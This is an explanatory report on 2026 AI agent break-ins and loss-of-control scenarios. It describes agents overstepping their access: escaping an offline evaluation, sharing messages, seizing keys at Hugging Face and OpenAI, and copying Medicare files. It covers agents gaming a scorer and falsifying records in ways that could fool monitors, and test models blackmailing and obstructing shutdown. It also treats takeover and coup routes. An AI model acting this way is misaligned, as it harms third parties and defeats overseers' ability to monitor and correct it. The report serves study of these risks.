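More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the 32-step attack, cheated least, and among OpenAI's three models the cheating rate fell and then rose. However, in a separate evaluation in September 2026, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. So far the developer and the training seem to matter at least as much as capability, but this is a guess based on only a few models.

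Cheating in a test is also very different from wanting to rule. A student who steals exam answers wants a good mark, not control of the school. Instrumental convergence doesn't require any ambition beyond achieving a goal like this. But the tests provide no evidence that a system would go far enough in pursuing its goal to disempower anyone, which is the claim Thorstad doubts.

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated office jobs at invented companies. In these scenarios, the company's plans clashed with the model's assigned goal, or the company intended to replace the model. Models from every developer at least sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmailing someone or leaking documents. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do such things in an ordinary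 office. In other simulated tests, some models have obstructed their own shutdown. Newer models may behave differently.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test might therefore partly reflect a model's suspicion that it is being watched. A test could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model treats an obviously artificial plot as a story and plays the villain.

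Tests of AI can also have effects outside the test. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people without being asked to.

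## What deployed AI systems have gained, and whether they kept it

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies and government agencies without anyone telling them to. Unlike the simulated networks, these targets had owners who could lock an intruder out, so the cases give some evidence about whether an AI system can keep what it takes. The useful facts about each case are what the system gained, how long it kept it, who noticed, and how people reversed it. Most of the agents ran on models that developers were still training or testing, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, so a released product might behave better.

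### Two days inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text, though some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

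According to OpenAI's technical report, the AI systems ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories, and collected keys to the company's cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents kept this access for about two days, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and responded without knowing whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen keys, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

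iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI didn't know either until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it. Unusual activity on its own network finally alerted OpenAI on 19 July, the same day that agents there became administrators of a research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI connected the two attacks, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

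### Locked out and back in three days

The agents had held a position inside OpenAI's systems for much longer than at Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the server to access the internet. A month later, they had administrator privileges on the server.

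People at OpenAI saw parts of this and let it continue. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the server didn't realise how much the messages mattered. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test and said there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI took the server offline only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed it.

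On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents rebuilt the message board and regained internet access. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. So wiping the server deleted the messages, but probably didn't remove the agents' tendency to look for a way to send them. Albuquerque also lost Goa and soon retook it, but he returned with his own ships, whereas here a new set of agents regained access.

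On 19 July, agents running on yet another model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators again.

No single agent lasted long. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI discovered the attack, and activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. But their access persisted through notes, leftover keys and trained habits. Short-lived agents may therefore be able to keep a hold on a computer system if their successors can find what they left.

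### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

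The agents wanted a better test score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions. Both agree that the scorer OpenAI used didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

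This looks much like instrumental convergence. Credentials, internet access and administrator privileges would help with almost any task, and OpenAI says that some agents stopped thinking about their own task and began collecting such things for the group. A goal they couldn't reach by permitted means and a reluctance to give up were enough to cause this, without any evolved drive. Training may have strengthened that reluctance. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and scoring code during one training run, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

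Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, but many of these agents did roughly that for a test score, even though some had noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. Still, breaking into one company is far from disempowering humanity.

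Other agents did behave more like Thorstad. Some read the board, decided that the attack was unethical and left. A few sabotaged the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to, saying this would manipulate a real person. The agents ran on only a few models, so the same model could produce both attackers and objectors.

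The incident also bears on how much intelligence matters. The internal model that did most of the damage was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor role. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This fits Henrich's account of human power better than the idea of a single brilliant machine.

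One agent became something like a manager. It was a newcomer that, about ten hours after the board began, received a file of research from the board's founding agent and started giving out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had taken on work that originated with it. It presumably wasn't much cleverer than the others, since it ran on one of the same few models. It gained its position by organising agents that were duplicating each other's work.

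METR's account has limits. It covers about a week, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges having considered that such a report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in.

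### Eight weeks before anyone looked

Another break-in took much longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. When one agency's website blocked its access to some data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health system. It copied unpublished statistics and some internal files, but apparently no personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, places the break-in between about four and five in the morning. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access.

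Nobody noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI came across it by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, while reviewing billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff there read the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email.

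| What agents gained | How long they held it | Who noticed | How people reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access through an OpenAI server | 26 May to 5 July | One OpenAI team in late May; others after the server crashed | OpenAI took the server offline, but agents were back on 8 July |
| Hugging Face's servers and keys | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within days | It rebuilt machines and replaced keys |
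| Control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 to 20 July | OpenAI, the same day | It deleted accounts, began a rebuild and shut down models |
| Unpublished Medicare files | About an hour | OpenAI, almost eight weeks later | The agency secured the portal, but nobody can undo the copying |

None of these gains became lasting control, because people took the access back or the agent left. But the table shows that the people opposing the agents varied widely in how alert they were. Hugging Face faced thousands of automated actions over a weekend, which are easier to spot than one short visit to an old portal. An agent that tried to keep its access to the portal might have had weeks to do so before its developer looked.

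Detection has since become faster. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. The Medicare notice had taken 83 days, but he said real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

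By 10 November, the Australian government had accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and fine companies, and to require companies to report incidents. It may also make it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no existing law. The government has not decided how quickly companies will have to report incidents. It hopes to pass legislation in 2027, so for now the main check on agents like this one is still the company that runs them.

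OpenAI isn't the only developer with such incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. One of its managers told the Sydney hearing that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of records and found no break-ins like OpenAI's at Australian sites. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Some attempts fail at the first obstacle. In one of 122 UK AI Security Institute runs with live internet access, an agent offered malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

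### Pulling the plug

Russell thinks a superintelligent system would have taken steps to stop anyone from shutting it down, but the models of 2026 had not. When OpenAI decided to shut down the model behind the attack, it did so within days, locked away the stored copies and moved staff to security work. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by earning rewards) for its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

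OpenAI paused training of its newest models again in September, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company lost money and time by doing so, though no law required it to. These decisions are good evidence that people can still stop a model once they have decided to.

Deciding took longer. Sixty days passed between the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the end of all work on the model. An AI system can keep running without resisting shutdown if nobody thinks of shutting it down, and most of the delay arose because people who noticed a problem either didn't understand it or didn't tell the right colleagues.

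Shelving a release also has a limited effect. OpenAI kept one version from the public but continued developing the line, and by 1 December the AI Security Institute had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest network. A pause by one company doesn't bind its competitors either, and OpenAI warns that other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable.

### Machines that watch machines

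No group of people could read billions of runs, so companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI. LeCun argued that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would beat it. OpenAI's findings give his argument some support. After the attack, OpenAI tested the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning and alert a person when something looks wrong. It concluded that they would have alerted someone more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests.

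The ordinary product safeguards would also have helped. When OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

Both results come from the company whose models caused the damage, and it had improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so a new kind of misconduct might be harder to spot. The agents had also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read them. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The same technique could fool a monitor that does read the records.

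Hugging Face also used AI for defence. It found the intrusion through monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out serious warnings. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

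People still made the important decisions in both companies, but they relied on machines to detect when a decision was needed. When one of its most serious alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It hopes eventually to have systems that shut down dangerous activity with no person involved. That would be faster, but it would also give machines one of the few decisions that almost everyone agrees people should be able to make.

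### Who goes short of electricity

An agent that takes over a server gains control of a little computing power. The far larger resources that people devote to AI are a test of the *Noema* essay's claim that AI doesn't compete with people because people supply what it needs.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. Only part of this electricity is for AI, since data centres also store photographs and process payments. At a global level, AI takes little electricity away from other uses.

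Local effects can be much larger, because data centres cluster. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, more than all urban homes combined. The independent market monitor for the grid that serves 13 American states, from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated that data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. Households pay part of that through their bills. In the ecologists' terms, electricity is a limiting resource in some places but not in others.

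AI controls none of this electricity. People decide where to build a data centre and what to charge it, and they can refuse to connect it, as Texas's pause on grid approvals shows. The *Noema* essay is therefore right that machines aren't taking the electricity, though households can still lose out to the companies that buy it. Cutting the supply would become harder if hospitals, banks and the grid operators themselves came to depend on the data centres.

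A case from an Australian gym had much lower stakes but came closer to direct competition. The country's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026) describes how a customer's AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't put that person back. One person gained at another's expense, and an AI agent had decided how far to go on the winner's behalf. With millions of such assistants, people might lose many small things to one another in ways that none of them chose.

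### Work handed over by choice

Companies are also voluntarily giving AI systems authority. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. If the figure is roughly right, an AI system directs a substantial part of the work that produces its successors. But Anthropic's managers still set the direction of that work and can take it back. The estimate is also the company's own, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is useful.

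Business adoption is harder to interpret. A survey that asks whether a company uses AI agents doesn't distinguish a company that lets an agent sort its mail from one that lets an agent approve loans. A better measure would be how many decisions take effect without human review, and how long the company would need to take them back.

Gradual disempowerment would happen through this kind of delegation. There was no intruder, and everybody noticed the change, but most were pleased with it. Such delegation is easy to reverse at first and may become harder to reverse each year. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents' position was weakest once people understood it.

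### Asking a chatbot what to do

People can also hand over their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, so that nobody had to read private messages. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might ask whether a partner was manipulative, accept the answer, and send a break-up message exactly as Claude had written it.

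Severe cases were rare. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to seriously distort a person's beliefs, about one in 2,100 their value judgements, and about one in 6,000 their actions. Milder forms were much more common. For a popular chatbot, even one in 6,000 could mean thousands of conversations a day. But the classification measured potential for harm, and a conversation rarely shows what the person did afterwards.

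Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. Companies can use such ratings to train their models, and a company that simply gave people what they liked would get more of these conversations. In most cases people asked Claude to decide, sometimes repeatedly, and it did so without pushing them.

The retirement of GPT-4o comes closest to a test of what happens when someone tries to take back such influence. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, by the company's own count.

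GPT-4o outlasted the first attempt to remove it by six months, far longer than the July agents held anything at Hugging Face. OpenAI kept it running because customers were attached to it, even though GPT-5 was more capable. GPT-4o didn't break in anywhere or plan to survive. The second time, OpenAI could refuse those customers because there were so few of them. Refusing would be much harder if a tenth of OpenAI's users felt that way, or if their employers couldn't work without the model.

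## Scenarios of lost control and what experts make of them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days, and GPT-4o's admirers only delayed its retirement. People would lose control permanently only if something stopped them from taking it back. Researchers have described many ways this could happen, some of which don't require an AI that nobody can match.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February, the report concluded that current systems showed early signs of such capabilities, but not at the level required. The break-ins that summer are evidence mainly about tendency and opportunity.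 In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the evidence as limited to separate component capabilities, which does not show that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

Writers don't always mean the same thing by "loss of control". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. Some of the definitions it found include failures that already happen, while others cover only very advanced or superintelligent systems. The table sorts the main scenarios by who ends up with power.

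| Route | Who holds power at the end | Must intelligence bring unchallenged dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| One system with a decisive strategic advantage | That system | Yes |
| Many AI systems together | The systems jointly, or nobody | Not for any one system, though a joint takeover needs them to overpower people |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that run on AI, or nobody in particular | No, AI only has to replace people at work |
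| A small human group using AI | That group | No, the AI has to obey the group and help it defeat other people |

### One system far ahead of the rest

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how a single machine might come to rule. A developer builds a system that is good at AI research, and the system uses this skill to improve itself. Each improvement helps with the next, so the system leaves its rivals behind. It behaves well while it is weak, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it has a decisive strategic advantage and nobody can stop it.

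A lot depends on how fast an AI system improves. If it took twenty years to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, competitors could copy its methods and stay close, but they would have no time to react if it took a week.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the details of how humanity would lose control hardly matter. In their 2025 book, they compare humanity to a chess player facing a far stronger opponent. The player can't predict the opponent's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison works if gaining power over the world is enough like chess. But chess players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board, so calculation decides almost everything. A machine would start without an army, a chip factory or the right to own anything.

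Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find it plausible that "a sufficiently intelligent system would be more powerful than humanity", and they assume for the rest of their argument that the system has this power. They then consider Sharadin's objection that an extreme amount of power is rarely much more useful to an agent than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior machine. They add that more resources would always help with some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", whereas a goal like "have fun tonight" requires only a limited amount.

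Sharadin's objection would be much stronger if taking over the world were hard. So the machine's motive depends partly on its capability, as it does in Tarsney's argument.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger seriously but report several reasons to doubt that any lead would be decisive. Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Some analysts worry that AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile shield, but Fearon, whose theory of war explains why bargains fail, argues that the other side could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly.

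Rendall and colleagues point out that the belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous even if it is false. A government that holds this belief may be quick to attack in a crisis. It may also cut corners on safety to gain that lead first, making it more likely that no government will control the resulting AI.

LeCun thinks defensive AI will keep up with hostile AI in this scenario. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes the argument as he made it on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry quickly, so no one keeps a decisive advantage for long. A hostile system that tried to persuade you would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He thinks countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history.

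Recent experience supports the claim about spreading. The best downloadable models have been only months behind the leading closed ones in hacking skill. But fast spreading helps attackers as well as defenders, and the defenders have to install their protection in time. The comparison with spam also makes the problem look easier than it is. A spam filter can miss a message every day and still be useful, because the user can simply delete it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another of Fridman's guests, argues that humanity gets no second chance with a risk to its existence.

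### Many systems together

A takeover by many systems wouldn't require any one of them to be much cleverer than people. Together they could do things that none of them could do alone, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

The systems would have to cooperate, though, and those from rival companies might have little reason to. Some of the agents that read the July message board refused to take part. LeCun's defence depends on such divisions, since he expects well-behaved systems to restrain the others. It would fail if most systems had the same fault, which is possible when companies train on similar data or run thousands of copies of one model.

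People might also lose control without any system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could cause this by itself. For example, automated traders, power-grid controllers and delivery systems could each respond sensibly to the others' errors and together bring a country to a halt, with no person or machine steering the outcome. Less intelligent systems could cause this as easily as brilliant ones, so the link between intelligence and dominance hardly matters here. But a country usually recovers from a blackout, and the disruption would count as loss of control only if people couldn't restore order, or could do so only at enormous sacrifice.

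*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower version, in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken a society that has come to depend on AI, until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. With no single system to switch off, much of the protection would have to come from how people fit AI into society and from making sure the people it displaces can still afford to live.

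### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and boycott, and partly because these institutions depend on people for work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

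For more than a century, pay for work has made up about 60% of America's economic output, and consumers now account for about 70% of spending. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. In the scenario, that need disappears in stages:

1. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. It also stops checking many of the AI's decisions, since checking slows it down.
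2. Employers and young people expect more of this and spend less on training. Human workers fall further behind, so the next replacement is easier to justify.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income. People have less to spend, so companies care less about what they want, and a strike no longer stops production.
4. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages. They lose a practical reason to keep the population educated and productive.
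5. Machines take over much of policing, administration and defence. A government no longer needs officers who might refuse an order, and it can detect unrest before it spreads.
6. People can still vote and protest, but a government now loses little by ignoring them.

The best evidence for the later steps comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Their governments tend to be less accountable, partly because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues also give South Korea and Taiwan as examples in the other direction. Both were autocracies that needed educated workers, and the researchers think investment in schooling helped them become democracies about two generations later.

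Norway has a great deal of oil and is still among the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. That suggests a country could keep its democracy through a similar change in where its money comes from. However, Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no country has yet had a government that needs none of these.

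Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems write, pass on and select would not have this limit. The nearest example so far, a mild one, is Sydney, a moody, manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, developers trained models on those texts, and models from other companies could then imitate the persona after a few lines of prompting.

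People could lose nearly all their influence over the economy and still live well, perhaps on shares or a state income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. The change may also be hard to foresee. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every job.

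Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the government to protect people's incomes, or the economy to restrain the government, often moves the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens read. Companies can also use their AI profits to lobby against limits. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

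Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that elections and courts might not keep a superintelligent authority in check. Legislatures already hand power to experts, as when they let a central bank set interest rates, but they can judge the bank's performance and take the power back. This works only if legislators can roughly follow what the experts are doing. Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements of good government and finds structural failures in four. Checks that now work independently would weaken together, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the system.

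Rost also uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which you are unfree if someone could interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. By that standard, a perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Domination in this sense does not depend on the motive that Zador and LeCun discuss.

The gradual scenario has weak points too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled when it could do 80% of the work, the people who did the other 20% might gain bargaining power, at least if few others could do those jobs. The steps also take time, and voters would keep real power during the early ones. They could require human police officers, for example, or give every citizen shares that nobody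 can sell. Kulveit and colleagues explain why such measures might fail but don't show that failure is inevitable. Their case is strongest where countries compete, because a government that keeps people in its army for the sake of democracy may fear losing to one that doesn't.

### A few people with loyal machines

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can collapse when enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials.

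They describe three ways it could happen. A leader might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Someone at an AI developer might give a model a secret loyalty that would stay hidden when the army or the civil service bought the model. Or a few people might temporarily have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or weapons design. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could be in a position to try.

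The critics' best-known objection, that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, may be true, but it doesn't help here because some humans already have that drive. Such a person would want an AI like the brilliant aide LeCun describes, who never wants the top job.

The danger of misuse grows as researchers get closer to solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue its operators' goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can't reliably use a misaligned system to seize power, because it may not do what they want, while an aligned system can help them do terrible things. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, though they think some techniques could in principle avoid this. They therefore want more work on governance and on methods of controlling AI that don't depend on its goals.

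LeCun's point about breakthroughs spreading quickly is more convincing against a coup than against a runaway machine. If a general's opponents have nearly the same AI as he does, he has lost much of his advantage. Rapid spread does less to prevent secret loyalties, because copies of a corrupted model would carry the loyalty with them. Nor does it prevent a government from gaining control of its own police and army, because citizens with equally good chatbots would still have no weapons.

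### Who would stop it?

Richards and colleagues say people would have chances to intervene, which they call "checkpoints", while automating the economy or when considering whether to give AI control of weapons. They expect these checkpoints to also show in advance when a hypothetical danger is becoming real. They therefore don't think extinction by AI should be a global priority now, just as societies spend little on deflecting asteroids. If a machine tried to manipulate people into building what it needed, the researchers would treat this like email fraud and respond with training and protective software.

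*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this line of thought into a formal argument. The first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of its resources, automate the economy and give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and they could still try to shut it down. The second premise is that people can intervene at every checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that they can prevent the disaster by deciding well.

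Swoboda and colleagues reject most of these checkpoints because they come after someone has built the superintelligence. Such a system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and persuade people to help it. It could also store copies of itself in many places and embed itself so deeply in the power grid that shutting it down would hurt everyone. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build it, where people would have to recognise that a system would be dangerous and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, and note that no leading developer joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

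Their case against the later checkpoints assumes that intelligence brings great power. They define a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, and infer that it would probably find a way round any obstacle. Anyone who doubts the assumption will doubt the inference. A developer would also probably build many weaker systems first, and those can fail in ways that people notice. The 2026 break-ins were warnings of this kind, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. That is more than Swoboda and colleagues' example suggests would happen, but it was one company acting after the harm.

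A checkpoint also works only if someone wants to use it. The papers by Richards and colleagues and by Swoboda and colleagues discuss extinction, not gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, checkpoints are everywhere, but a mine manager who reaches one sees AI as a cheaper way to run the mine and doesn't want to stop it. In a coup, the person in charge of the checkpoint may be the one plotting it.

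People could prepare for the possibility that every checkpoint fails. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident doesn't become a catastrophe. Such preparation would be useful against a system somewhat like those of 2026, but much less useful against Bostrom's machine, which is assumed to have already planned for it.

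### When governments should act on a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

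*AI as Normal Technology* recommends measures that would be worth having whoever is right about the risks, such as better defences against hacking. It opposes trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, partly because this would concentrate power and make society depend on those few never failing. This objection is especially strong if one fears a coup, because the policy would create the exclusive access that a plotter needs.

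Their argument is weaker when a harm can't be undone. Governments often act before they have reliable probabilities, and waiting for better evidence also carries risk. If Bostrom's scenario were right, the decisive evidence might arrive too late to use. But governments can address the risk without taking emergency powers. Rendall and colleagues, who fear a loss of control much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, want the United States to improve AI safety, both on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race with China.

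### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues tried to identify what underlies people's disagreements about AI. They used AI models to extract guests' arguments from almost eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, up to March 2026. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, kept the pairs with contradictory conclusions, and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others went away.

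| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often such claims appear |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology, and neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. They disagree on questions of capability and durability, namely whether machines will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep pace and whether many good AI systems could repair the damage a bad one does.

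The optimists argued six times that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, and ten times that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some of them may therefore be more confident that nobody will build a superintelligence soon than that one would be harmless, and AI progress could change their minds. On the other side, the most common mechanism for losing control was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans.

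These figures describe what guests said on one podcast, and a single host chose the guests. Most of the speakers never answered each other, and some spoke years before today's systems existed. For 76% of the conclusions in the study, the models filled in at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196 of them, but their check didn't cover whether the models correctly identified the root of each disagreement.

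In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with good records, to discuss their differences over several weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

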